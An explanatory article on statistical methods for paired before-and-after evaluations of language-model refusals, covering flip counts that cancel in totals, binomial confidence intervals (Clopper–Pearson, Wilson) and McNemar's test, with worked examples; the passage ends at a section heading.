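# Reporting small paired comparisons of model behaviour: flip counts, binomial intervals and changes that cancel

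## The paired table: how a total stays level while answers change

Evaluators often need to know whether a change to a language model, such as a new version, further training, compression or a reworded system prompt, altered its behaviour. In a paired comparison, they give the model the same prompts before and after the change and label every answer. For refusals, the labels are "refused" and "complied", and the simplest summary is the number of prompts refused before and after. These two totals can match even when many answers changed, because prompts the model has started to answer offset prompts it has started to refuse.

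Here is a constructed example; its numbers come from no real model. An evaluator has 40 prompts. The model refuses 14 of them before an update and 14 of them after it. Matching the two labels prompt by prompt gives this table:

| | After: refused | After: complied | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: refused** | a = 9 | b = 5 | 14 |
| **Before: complied** | c = 5 | d = 21 | 26 |
| **Total after** | 14 | 26 | n = 40 |

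The model refused 9 prompts both times and complied with 21 both times. The other 10 are flips, meaning prompts whose label differs between the two runs. Five went from refused to complied (b) and five from complied to refused (c).

There are a + b refusals before the update and a + c after it, so the net change is c − b, here 5 − 5 = 0. The number of flips is b + c, here 10, which makes the flip rate 10/40, or 25%. The rates in each direction are b/n and c/n, both 12.5% in this case. The total can stay level while a quarter of the answers change because flips in opposite directions cancel in the net change but are added together in the flip count.

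The same arithmetic applies when answers are scored as right or wrong, and some researchers who score them this way call the flip rate churn. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, give the example of a two-point benchmark gain made up of 100 items answered more reliably and 80 answered less reliably. For this reason, *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which tracks right and wrong answers through successive revisions of a prompt, measures churn separately from the net difference. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a study of version updates to small open models, reports that the accuracy gains were "the net residual of opposing item-level movements".

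Papers don't all assign the letters to the same cells. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a for items that both models got wrong and b for items that only the older model got right. Anyone borrowing a formula from another paper should first check which direction of change its b counts.

### What two totals leave open

Suppose the evaluator had kept only the totals, 14 and 14. The number of prompts refused both times, a, is then unknown. Whatever it is, 14 − a prompts left the refused group and 14 − a others joined it, and a can be any whole number from 0 to 14. So there may have been no flips at all, or as many as 14 in each direction:

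| Refused both times (a) | Refused, then complied (b) | Complied, then refused (c) | Complied both times (d) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 25% |
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 70% |

Every row has 14 refusals before and 14 after. In the last row, the model no longer refuses any of the original 14 prompts and refuses 14 others instead.

The same reasoning works for any two refusal totals, r₁ and r₂, out of n prompts. The number of flips is at least the difference between r₁ and r₂, and at most r₁ + r₂ or 2n − r₁ − r₂, whichever is smaller. If a model refuses almost nothing or almost everything both times, few flips can cancel out. The most can cancel when it refuses half the prompts both times. With 20 refusals out of 40 each time, for example, all 40 answers could have flipped.

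Published tables often report only totals. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports total refusals before and after training that made models sound friendlier. On a disinformation task of 2,675 items, Llama-8B refused 65 times before and 66 times after. If both runs covered the same items, anywhere from 1 to 131 of them flipped, and readers can't narrow that range from the table. The totals for the larger Llama-70B on the same task, 67 and 12, are more informative because, under the same assumption, between 55 and 79 items flipped. The range of possible flips is widest relative to the difference between the totals when the totals are nearly level, which is also when a reader is most likely to conclude that nothing changed.

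When a total stays level, only labels matched prompt by prompt can show whether answers changed, and the matching needs care. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed models with their originals using public evaluation records, and kept an item only if the full text of the prompt was identical in both runs. Some pairs of runs had no items in common. The leaderboard had still published a score for each run, so a reader could subtract one from the other without learning that the two models had been given different questions.

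### Which question each number answers

The net change measures how far the overall refusal rate has moved. It suits someone who expects a similar mix of requests and wants to know how many users will meet a refusal. The flip rate measures how many prompts the model now treats differently. It matters to a developer whose product depends on particular requests going through, since a newly refused request breaks the product even if an unrelated request has started to work. The directional rates, b/n and c/n, separate new compliance from new refusal.

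None of these figures is a verdict on whether the change was good. That depends on which prompts flipped. Suppose that 20 of the 40 prompts are harmful requests, which the model ought to refuse, and 20 are harmless ones that merely sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The counts could then fall like this:

| | Harmful (20) | Harmless (20) | All (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
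| Refused before | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Refused after | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Refused, then complied | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Complied, then refused | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Before the update, the model refused 60% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Afterwards it refuses 35% of each, so its refusal rate no longer differs between the two kinds, but the total number of refusals is unchanged. If the "before" and "after" results were swapped, the update would have introduced that difference instead of removing it, and the combined two-by-two table would still contain 9, 5, 5 and 21. When prompts fall into kinds that call for different treatment, it makes sense to make a separate table for each kind.

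A total can also stay level because few answers changed. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 biology research prompts, five times each, and sorted the prompts by how dangerous the organism or protein was. Two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, both refused 75.0% of the time. Over 703 matched trials (a trial being one run of one prompt), 3 went from refused to complied and 3 went the other way, so the changes cancelled but were very few. The refusal rate rose from 32.9% to 33.3% on benign prompts and fell from 91.9% to 91.5% on borderline ones, a shift of about one trial in each group. The next version, Opus 4.7, refused in 112 trials where Opus 4.6 had complied and complied in 1 where Opus 4.6 had refused, so almost nothing cancelled and the net change was close to the total number of flips.

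Larger cancellations do occur. Singh's collection has 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one benchmark task. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, so about a third of the item scores changed while the total did not. Singh warns that an exact tie is more likely to happen by chance with so few questions, and that this case comes from the older, noisier part of the collection. It is therefore a poor guide to how large cancellations usually are.

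### The statistical terms

The evaluator usually wants to know how the model treats requests of this sort in general, but the 40 prompts are a sample, and another 40 would have given somewhat different counts. The standard approach, which Kübler and colleagues also take, is to treat the prompts as random draws from a larger population of prompts. This is a simplification when the prompts were hand-picked, and the population may be hypothetical.

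The binomial distribution describes how a count varies from sample to sample when every item has the same chance of counting. If each of n prompts flips with probability p, the probability of exactly k flips is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n prompts flip. With n = 40 and a true flip rate of 25%, an evaluator would see exactly 10 flips only about 14% of the time. The count would land between 5 and 15 in roughly 96 samples out of 100. An observed flip rate of 25% from 40 prompts is thus a fairly blurred reading of the true one.

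The formula assumes that outcomes are independent, meaning that once p is known, the outcome on one prompt gives no further information about the outcome on another. Forty rewordings of a single request would badly violate this assumption. The model would tend to treat them all alike, so the information they provide would be closer to that of one prompt than of 40. Repeated runs of a prompt cause the same problem. The 141 prompts in RefusalBench come in groups of three that share a task, and each prompt ran five times, so the 703 matched trials provide less information than 703 unrelated prompts would.

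A confidence interval is a range for the true rate, computed from the sample by a fixed rule. Coverage is how often that rule produces an interval containing the true rate. If many evaluators each drew their own 40 prompts and computed an interval with 95% coverage, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true flip rate. The 95% describes the rule, and it is a mistake to read it as the probability that the true rate lies inside one particular computed interval. This mistake is very common, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found it and related errors even among people with advanced statistical training. Several formulas for such intervals exist, and they give noticeably different answers with small samples.

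A null hypothesis is the explanation that a test tries to rule out, for instance that flips in the two directions are equally likely. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as far from it as the one observed. If flips in both directions are equally likely, ten flips are like ten tosses of a fair coin. The probability of nine or more landing the same way is 22/1,024, about 2%, so a split of 9 against 1 would be hard to attribute to chance. A split of 5 against 5 is the most even possible, so its p-value is 1, but this is not evidence that the model's behaviour stayed the same. Singh's case, with 34 flips each way, also has a p-value of 1, although a third of the scores had changed. McNemar's test, the test of net change, uses the same reasoning and checks only whether flips are more likely in one direction than the other.

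The last term, sampling temperature, comes from language models rather than statistics. A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment from a list of candidates with probabilities attached, and the temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At zero the model should always take the most likely candidate; at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Weidener and colleagues ran their models at 0.7, so the same model could refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Kübler and colleagues point out that even at zero the output can vary with the hardware, the software and the batch in which a request runs, because of rounding in the arithmetic. Xu and Wu report that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not accept a temperature setting. Some flips will therefore appear even when the model has not changed, and an evaluator has to measure how many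 before attributing the rest to the update.

### Why the pairing matters

The two refusal rates, both 14 out of 40, come from the same prompts, so they are not independent in the way that surveys of different people are. Quinn McNemar's *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947) is the classic warning against treating such results as separate samples. In a sentence that Kübler and colleagues quote, McNemar wrote that in many situations "the two proportions are not based on independent samples", and that the calculation of error has to take account of this. The same is true when doctors examine the same patients before and after a treatment.

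The binomial formula needs different prompts to be independent of one another, but the two answers to the same prompt can still be closely related. The model is likely to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe in both runs and a request for a soup recipe in neither. In the constructed example, the model's second run refused 9 of the 14 prompts it had refused before (64%), but only 5 of the 26 it had answered before (19%). If the two runs were unrelated, both figures would be near 35%.

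The effect on the uncertainty is easy to work out. Statisticians measure chance variation by the variance, and its square root, the standard deviation, is the typical size of the error. For two separate samples the variances add up:

(0.35 × 0.65)/40 + (0.35 × 0.65)/40 ≈ 0.0114

The standard deviation is then about 10.7 percentage points, or 4.3 prompts. For paired data, score each prompt +1 if it became a refusal, −1 if it stopped being one and 0 if its label stayed the same. The net change is the average of these scores, and its variance is

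[(b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)²]/n = (0.25 − 0)/40 ≈ 0.0063

which gives a standard deviation of 7.9 points, or 3.2 prompts. The 30 prompts that kept their label contribute nothing, since they cannot push the net change either way.

If the second run were unrelated to the first, the expected number of flips would be 2 × 14 × 26/40, or 18.2. Putting 18.2 flips into the paired formula gives the same 10.7 points as the separate-samples calculation, so an evaluator who ignores the pairing is in effect assuming about 18 flips when the table has 10. The error grows as the two runs become more alike. For a model with about 50% accuracy and a flip rate of about 10%, typical of the compressed models Kübler and colleagues study, they show that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard deviation by a factor of about 2.2, enough to make a real decline look like noise.

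The separate-samples standard deviation can also be too small. With 14 flips in each direction, the most that the totals allow, the paired standard deviation is 13.2 points. Even a reader who cares only about the net change therefore needs the flip count, because the same two totals of 14 can have very different margins of error.

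## An interval for the flip rate: Clopper–Pearson and Wilson

In the constructed example, 10 of the 40 prompts flipped, so the best single estimate of the flip rate is 25%. Readers also need to know how far the true rate might lie from that figure. Most introductory textbooks offer the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, k/n for k flips among n prompts, and the square root is the standard error, an estimate of how much p̂ varies from sample to sample. The multiplier is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution, or bell curve, lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. This is the Wald interval. For 10 flips out of 40 it is 25% plus or minus 13.4 points, or 11.6% to 38.4%, which looks reasonable.

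### Where the usual formula breaks down

If none of the 40 prompts had flipped, p̂ and the standard error would both be 0, and the interval would run from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this would mean that the model never changes its answer to requests of this kind. Yet if the true flip rate were 5%, about 13% of samples of 40 would contain no flips.

When the count is small but above zero, the interval can include negative rates, which are impossible. One flip out of 40 gives an interval from −2.3% to 7.3%, and the lower limit is also negative for two or three flips. Some analysts replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution, the standard small-sample correction for averages. With no flips, however, the standard error is zero, so the interval still has zero width. The bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the observed ones, also gives a zero-width interval in that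 case, because none of the new samples can contain a flip.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. With 40 prompts and a low flip rate, the distribution of the count is lumpy and lopsided, so a bell curve fits it badly. The formula also calculates the standard error from p̂, so a sample with too few flips gives both an estimate that is too low and a margin of error that is too small.

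Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how much this matters for tests of language models. They drew 100 true success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this five times and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell well short of 95%. Wilson intervals came close to the stated level at every size.

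The failures at the extremes also occur in real results. Bowyer and colleagues computed error bars for models on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition, and in both they found bars with zero width and bars that extended outside the range from 0 to 1. They scored answers as right or wrong, but the arithmetic is the same for "flipped" or "did not flip". They decline to name a sample size at which the formula becomes safe, because that depends on the true rate, which is not known in advance.

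Textbooks offer such thresholds, but *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that they are unreliable. A common one is at least 5, or at least 10, expected cases of each outcome. With 40 prompts and a true rate of 50%, the expected count is 20 of each, yet the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of only 91.9%. Coverage is this low because samples with 14 or 26 flips, which are about 4% of the total, give intervals that just miss 50%. With 14 flips, for example, the interval runs from 20.2% to 49.8%.

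Coverage does not improve steadily with more data either. With 17 prompts and the same true rate, it is 95.1%, higher than with 40. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% at 591 observations but 79.2% at 592. A flip rate that low is plausible after a minor update, so even an evaluator with several hundred prompts should avoid the formula.

### Clopper–Pearson: two tests on the binomial tails

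In 1934, C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson proposed an interval that uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a bell-curve approximation. The interval contains every possible true flip rate for which the observed count would be neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low.

For a 95% interval, each test gets half of the 5% error. Take low rates first. If the true flip rate were 5%, ten or more flips out of 40 would happen about once in 50,000 samples, so 5% is not a credible value. Higher candidate rates make ten or more flips more likely, and the lower limit, p_L, is the rate at which the probability reaches 2.5%. The upper limit, p_U, is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one has become that unlikely:

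P(k or more flips, if the rate is p_L) = 0.025

P(k or fewer flips, if the rate is p_U) = 0.025

With patience, anyone can solve these by trial and error, adding up terms of the binomial formula. For 10 flips out of 40:

| Candidate rate | Probability of 10 or more flips | Probability of 10 or fewer flips |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.7% | |
| 13% | 2.9% | |
| 41% | | 2.6% |
| 42% | | 2.0% |

The lower limit lies between 12% and 13%, and a finer search puts it at 12.7%. The upper limit is 41.2%.

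Software finds the limits directly with the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. To see the connection, imagine that each prompt draws a random number between 0 and 1 and flips if its number is below p. There are k or more flips exactly when the k-th smallest of the n numbers is below p. The k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. If B(q; s, t) stands for the point that has a share q of the beta distribution with parameters s and t below it, the limits are

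p_L = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1)

p_U = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

For 10 flips out of 40, the 95% Clopper–Pearson limits are the beta quantiles B(0.025; 10, 31) and B(0.975; 11, 30). The lower limit is 0% when there are no flips, and the upper limit is 100% when every prompt flips. SciPy's `binomtest` function in Python computes this interval under the name "exact".

The Clopper–Pearson interval is called "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities without approximation. Whatever the true flip rate is, the 95% interval misses it only if the observed count falls in one of two tails of the binomial distribution, each with probability at most 2.5%. Coverage is therefore at least 95% if the binomial model holds.

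### Wilson: solving the score equation

Edwin B. Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but changes the standard error. To test whether the true rate could be some value p, it uses the standard error that p itself implies, √(p(1 − p)/n), and not one estimated from the sample. Statisticians call this a score test. The limits of the interval are the two values of p that lie exactly 1.96 of these standard errors from the observed rate. With z = 1.96, they solve

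(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n

This is a quadratic equation in p. For 10 flips out of 40, p̂ is 0.25 and z²/n is 3.8416/40, or 0.09604, so

(0.25 − p)² = 0.09604 × p(1 − p)

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

1.09604p² − 0.59604p + 0.0625 = 0

The two solutions are 0.142 and 0.402, so the interval runs from 14.2% to 40.2%. Solving the same equation with letters in place of numbers gives a general formula:

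[k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For 5 flips out of 40, k + z²/2 is 5 + 1.92 = 6.92. The square root is √(4.375 + 0.960) = 2.31, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 4.53. Dividing 6.92 − 4.53 and 6.92 + 4.53 by n + z² = 43.84 gives Wilson limits of 5.5% and 26.1%.

The centre of the Wilson interval is the rate an evaluator would get after adding 1.92 imaginary flips and 1.92 imaginary non-flips to the data. This moves the centre towards 50%, here from 25% to 27.2%. Both limits stay between 0 and 1. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, simplified the method for teaching by adding two of each outcome and then applying the textbook formula. The shortcut works well on average, although its lower limit is negative when there are no flips out of 40.

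The intervals for several counts compare as follows:

| Flips out of 40 | Usual formula | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (25%) | 11.6% to 38.4% | 12.7% to 41.2% | 14.2% to 40.2% |
| 5 (12.5%) | 2.3% to 22.7% | 4.2% to 26.8% | 5.5% to 26.1% |
| 1 (2.5%) | −2.3% to 7.3% | 0.1% to 13.2% | 0.4% to 12.9% |
| 0 (0%) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% |

The row for 5 flips applies to each direction in the example. Clopper–Pearson and Wilson differ by at most 1.5 percentage points at either end, and their upper limits are especially close. Both intervals are wide enough that an evaluator who saw 10 flips can't rule out a true rate of 15% or of 40%.

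### No flips, and the rule of three

When none of n prompts flips, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 8.8% for 40 prompts. This limit is the flip rate p at which the probability of no flips, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 0.025. Wilson's upper limit is z²/(n + z²), also 8.8%.

The rule of three, a shortcut for a slightly different figure, gives 3/n as an upper bound on the rate of something that never happened in n tries. For 40 prompts, that is 7.5%. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Without the approximation, the bound for 40 prompts is 7.2%.

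This is a one-sided bound because the full 5% error is assigned to the chance that the true rate is higher. We can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 7.5%. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% error at the upper end, so its version of the shortcut has a larger numerator. Agresti and Coull give the formula as 3.69/n, which is 9.2% for 40 prompts.

An evaluator who wants a one-sided bound should decide on it before running the prompts. The bound seems natural when there are no flips, because the lower limit is zero anyway, but evaluators usually choose it after seeing the zero, which can reduce coverage. Suppose an evaluator reports a one-sided bound when there are no flips and an ordinary two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval otherwise. If the true flip rate is 7.3%, about 4.8% of samples of 40 have no flips and give an upper bound of 7.2%, which is below the true rate.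 Another 2.4% have seven or more flips and give intervals that lie entirely above it. Coverage under this mixed rule is 92.7%, below the guaranteed 95%.

### Why coverage can't be exactly 95%

With 40 prompts, the flip count can take only 41 values, from 0 to 40, so each method can produce only 41 intervals. Coverage at a given true rate is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain that rate. When the true rate crosses the end of an interval, the probability of that interval's count is added to or removed from the total, so coverage jumps.

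When the true flip rate is 25%, Clopper–Pearson can leave out the lowest counts only if their combined probability is at most 2.5%, and the same limit applies to the highest counts. It can leave out four or fewer flips (1.6%) but not five or fewer (4.3%), and 17 or more (1.2%) but not 16 or more (2.6%). Its total error is therefore 2.8%, below the permitted 5%, and its coverage is 97.2%. Statisticians call the interval conservative because it leaves some of the permitted error unused.

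Wilson's method has no such cap, because its cut-offs come from a bell curve that only approximates the binomial probabilities. At a true rate of 25%, its interval for 16 flips also misses the true rate, which brings coverage to 95.8%. At a true rate of 26.2%, coverage falls to 93.0% because the intervals for 5 and 16 flips both narrowly miss the true rate: the first ends at 26.1% and the second starts at 26.3%.

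The binomial formula gives these coverages for 40 prompts:

| True flip rate | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44% | 16.2% | 83.8% | 98.6% |
| 25.0% | 94.5% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| 26.2% | 91.1% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| 50.0% | 91.9% | 96.2% | 96.2% |

The first row shows Wilson's worst weakness. The Wilson interval for a single flip starts at 0.443%. If the true rate is just below that, the interval misses it whenever a sample has at least one flip, which happens 16% of the time. Agresti and Coull found that this dip in coverage never goes away. More prompts only move it closer to a true rate of zero. With 10 observations, minimum coverage is 83.5%, at a true rate of 1.8%, and with 100 it is 83.8%, at a true rate of 0.2%.

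### Choosing between them

The case for Wilson rests on average performance. Agresti and Coull computed the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over all true rates from 0 to 1:

| Method | 15 observations | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 81.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 92.2% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Mid-p | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

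The 92.2% figure for the usual formula at 100 observations is close to the 92.5% that Bowyer and colleagues found by simulation 27 years later. With 50 observations, Wilson's coverage was within two percentage points of 95% for 94% of the possible true rates, while Clopper–Pearson's was that close for only 62%. Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use intervals understand "95%" as a long-run average over many problems, not a worst case, and by that standard Wilson is clearly better. Brown and colleagues also recommend Wilson for samples of 40 or fewer, along with a Bayesian alternative, and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on a guaranteed minimum coverage.

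Some statisticians do insist on coverage of at least 95%. In a comment printed with that paper, George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" In another comment, Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating too much coverage as being as bad as too little. They also pointed out that more elaborate intervals, which a computer finds by searching, never fall below 95% and are shorter than Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues replied that even these could be 8% to 10% longer on average than the intervals they recommend. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that exact intervals are still widely used despite criticism from methodologists.

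There is some reason to discount Wilson's good average coverage when estimating flip rates. The average counts a true rate of 60% as heavily as one of 0.5%, but a minor update may well change very few answers, and Wilson's coverage dips deeply at some very low rates. However, these dips come from the lower limit. When the true rate is just under 0.44%, the Wilson intervals that miss it do so because their lower limit is 0.44% or higher. A developer who wants to know how high the flip rate could be will look at the upper limit, where the two methods nearly agree when there are few flips.

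Clopper–Pearson is the better choice, despite its wider intervals, when somebody will hold the evaluator to the bound. For example, a release rule might require that the rate at which a model newly answers harmful requests is below 10%. The decision happens once, so good average coverage over many other problems is of little help, and a critic could fairly object to a method whose true error rate might exceed the stated one. For 10 flips out of 40, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 28.5 percentage points wide and the Wilson interval is 26.0. Wilson is the better default for describing results, especially in tables with many rates that nobody will test against a threshold. The evaluator should choose the method before seeing the results, since picking the more favourable interval afterwards undermines the coverage of both.

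Two other intervals fall between these. The mid-p interval changes the Clopper–Pearson tests by counting only half the probability of the observed count in each tail, which removes most of the excess width but also the strict coverage guarantee. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and uses the data to update a prior distribution of plausible rates. Its limits are B(0.025; k + ½, n − k + ½) and B(0.975; k + ½, n − k + ½), which are 13.6% and 39.8% for 10 flips out of 40. Brown and colleagues show that the mid-p and Jeffreys limits are almost the same over most of the range. The Jeffreys interval needs care when there are no flips. For 0 out of 30, its upper limit is only 8.0%, and the correction Brown and colleagues propose raises it to 11.6%, the same as Clopper–Pearson's.

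The choice between these methods matters less than whether the prompts are independent. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that came in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which assume independent questions, fell short of their stated coverage, as did a version of the usual formula with a correction for grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached its stated coverage at every sample size. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee therefore holds for 40 unrelated prompts but not for eight requests worded five ways each. For an evaluator with no model of the grouping, the safest simple option is to use one prompt from each group.

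### Which prompts belong in the denominator

All the rates so far have used the full 40 prompts as the denominator. A rate for flips in one direction can also reasonably use only the prompts that could have flipped that way, and the result can look very different. The five prompts that went from refused to complied are 12.5% of all prompts, b/n, but 36% of the 14 prompts that the model refused before the update, b/(a + b).

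| Rate | Count | Share | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compliance, out of all prompts: b/n | 5/40 | 12.5% | 5.5% to 26.1% |
| New compliance, out of earlier refusals: b/(a + b) | 5/14 | 35.7% | 16.3% to 61.2% |
| New refusal, out of all prompts: c/n | 5/40 | 12.5% | 5.5% to 26.1% |
| New refusal, out of earlier compliance: c/(c + d) | 5/26 | 19.2% | 8.5% to 37.9% |

The first rate, b/n, estimates how often a request from this mix is refused before the update and answered after it. It suits someone counting affected requests. The second, b/(a + b), estimates the share of the model's earlier refusals that have become answers. A safety team would want this second rate if the 14 refusals were the right response, because someone who sees only the 12.5% figure could easily overlook the loss of more than a third of them.

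The choice of prompts also affects the two rates differently. If the evaluator adds 40 harmless requests that the model answers both times, b/n halves to 6.25%, although the model has behaved exactly as before, and b/(a + b) stays at 36%. Also, b can't exceed the number of earlier refusals, which limits b/n to 35% in the original sample. This makes b/n a poor basis for comparing studies whose prompts drew refusals at different rates. The two rates differ widely in RefusalBench, where Opus 4.7 newly refused in 112 trials, about 16% of all trials but nearly two-thirds of those in which Opus 4.6 had complied.

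The smaller denominator makes the estimate less precise. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 14 is 45 percentage points wide, more than twice as wide as the one for 5 out of 40, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is wider still, from 12.8% to 64.9%. Both intervals also treat the 14 earlier refusals as fixed, though another run of the old model might have refused a slightly different set, so some of the five flips may be run-to-run variation. An evaluator can report both rates if each appears as a count over its denominator, such as 5/14, so that readers can tell them apart.

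### Why the two directions can't be subtracted

The limits of the two directional intervals are not enough to give a valid interval for the net change, (c − b)/n. In the example, both directional rates have a Clopper–Pearson interval from 4.2% to 26.8%. Subtracting the lower limits from each other, and likewise the upper limits, gives an interval from 0 to 0, which would mean that the net change is certainly zero. Pairing one rate's lower limit with the other's upper limit gives −22.6 to +22.6 points, which is too wide because it assumes that one rate is at the top of its range while the other is at the bottom.

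Adding the variances of the two rates as if they were independent is closer, but it still understates the variation in their difference. A prompt that flips in one direction can't also flip in the other, so a sample with more flips one way tends to have fewer the other way. With five flips each way, adding the variances gives a standard deviation of 7.4 points, while the paired formula gives 7.9. The net change needs its own interval, calculated from b and c together.

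## Testing and bounding the net change

A test of the net change starts from the null hypothesis that the model's refusal rate over the whole population of prompts is the same before and after the update. Prompts that the model refuses both times add the same amount to both rates, so the rates are equal only if the two kinds of flip are equally probable. Any given flip is then equally likely to go in either direction. Given b + c flips in total, the number that went from refused to complied therefore follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability one half.

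### The exact test

The exact McNemar test applies the binomial formula to the flips alone. Write m for the number of flips, b + c, and k for the smaller of b and c. The two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2ᵐ

and p is 1 if b and c are equal. The sum covers every split at least as lopsided as the observed one in the same direction, and the 2 adds the equally lopsided splits in the other direction.

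Suppose five prompts flipped, all the same way. A fair coin lands the same way five times with probability 2/32, so p is 0.0625. With six such flips, p is 2/64, or 0.031. An evaluator who sees five or fewer flips therefore can't get a p-value below 0.05 from this test, however many prompts the evaluation contained. If one flip goes the opposite way, the test needs at least nine flips in total to get below 0.05. A 7–1 split (seven flips one way and one the other) gives 2 × (1 + 8)/256, or 0.070, and an 8–1 split gives 2 × (1 + 9)/512, or 0.039.

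*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the 8–1 case with 20 imaginary problems, on which a repair method fixes eight wrong answers and breaks one right answer. The paired test uses only these nine problems and leaves out the other 11. The repair raises the number of correct answers from 8 to 15, and the difference is significant on the paired test even though the separate 95% Wilson intervals for the two scores, 22% to 61% and 53% to 89%, overlap. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which scores several ways of prompting a model on the same 635 rules, warns against taking overlapping intervals in its results to mean "no significant difference".

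A two-sided exact p-value can be defined in more than one way, and for most binomial tests the definitions give different answers. Fay (2020), in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, a guide to an R package, proves that three common definitions agree for the exact McNemar's test, because the distribution of heads from a fair coin is symmetrical.

### The mid-p and asymptotic versions

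With so few possible splits, the exact p-value changes in large steps, and the probability of the observed split is often a large part of it. The mid-p version counts only half of that probability in each tail. When b and c differ, this subtracts the probability of the observed b from the two-sided p-value. For a 5–0 split, subtracting 1/32 reduces the p-value from 0.0625 to 0.031. When b and c are equal, the mid-p value is 1 minus half the probability of that split.

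The asymptotic test is the original version from McNemar's 1947 paper. It replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve, an approximation that improves as the number of flips grows:

z = (c − b)/√(b + c)

A value of z beyond 1.96 in either direction gives a p-value below 0.05. Some textbooks subtract 1 from the difference between b and c, ignoring its sign, before dividing. This "continuity correction" is meant to bring the bell curve closer to the stepped binomial distribution. The versions compare as follows:

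| Split of the flips | Exact | Mid-p | Asymptotic | Asymptotic, with continuity correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.046 | 0.134 |
| 5–0 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.074 |
| 6–0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 7–1 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.077 |
| 8–1 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| 9–2 | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.070 |

In three of these rows (5–0, 7–1 and 9–2), the exact and corrected tests give p-values above 0.05, while the mid-p and asymptotic tests give p-values below it. Fay uses the 9–2 split to show how much the inference can depend on the correction. With up to 20 flips, the mid-p and asymptotic tests disagree about significance at the 5% level only for a 4–0 split.

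Evaluators of language models use all of these tests. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the continuity-corrected test to compare models and scoring methods. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the common rule of using the exact test below 25 flips and the corrected test from 25 upwards. The corrected formula needs care when the flips balance. Applied literally to five flips each way, it gives (0 − 1)²/10, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.75 even though the split is perfectly even. When there are no flips, both asymptotic formulas divide by zero, and the usual convention is to report a p-value of 1.

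### When one direction is enough

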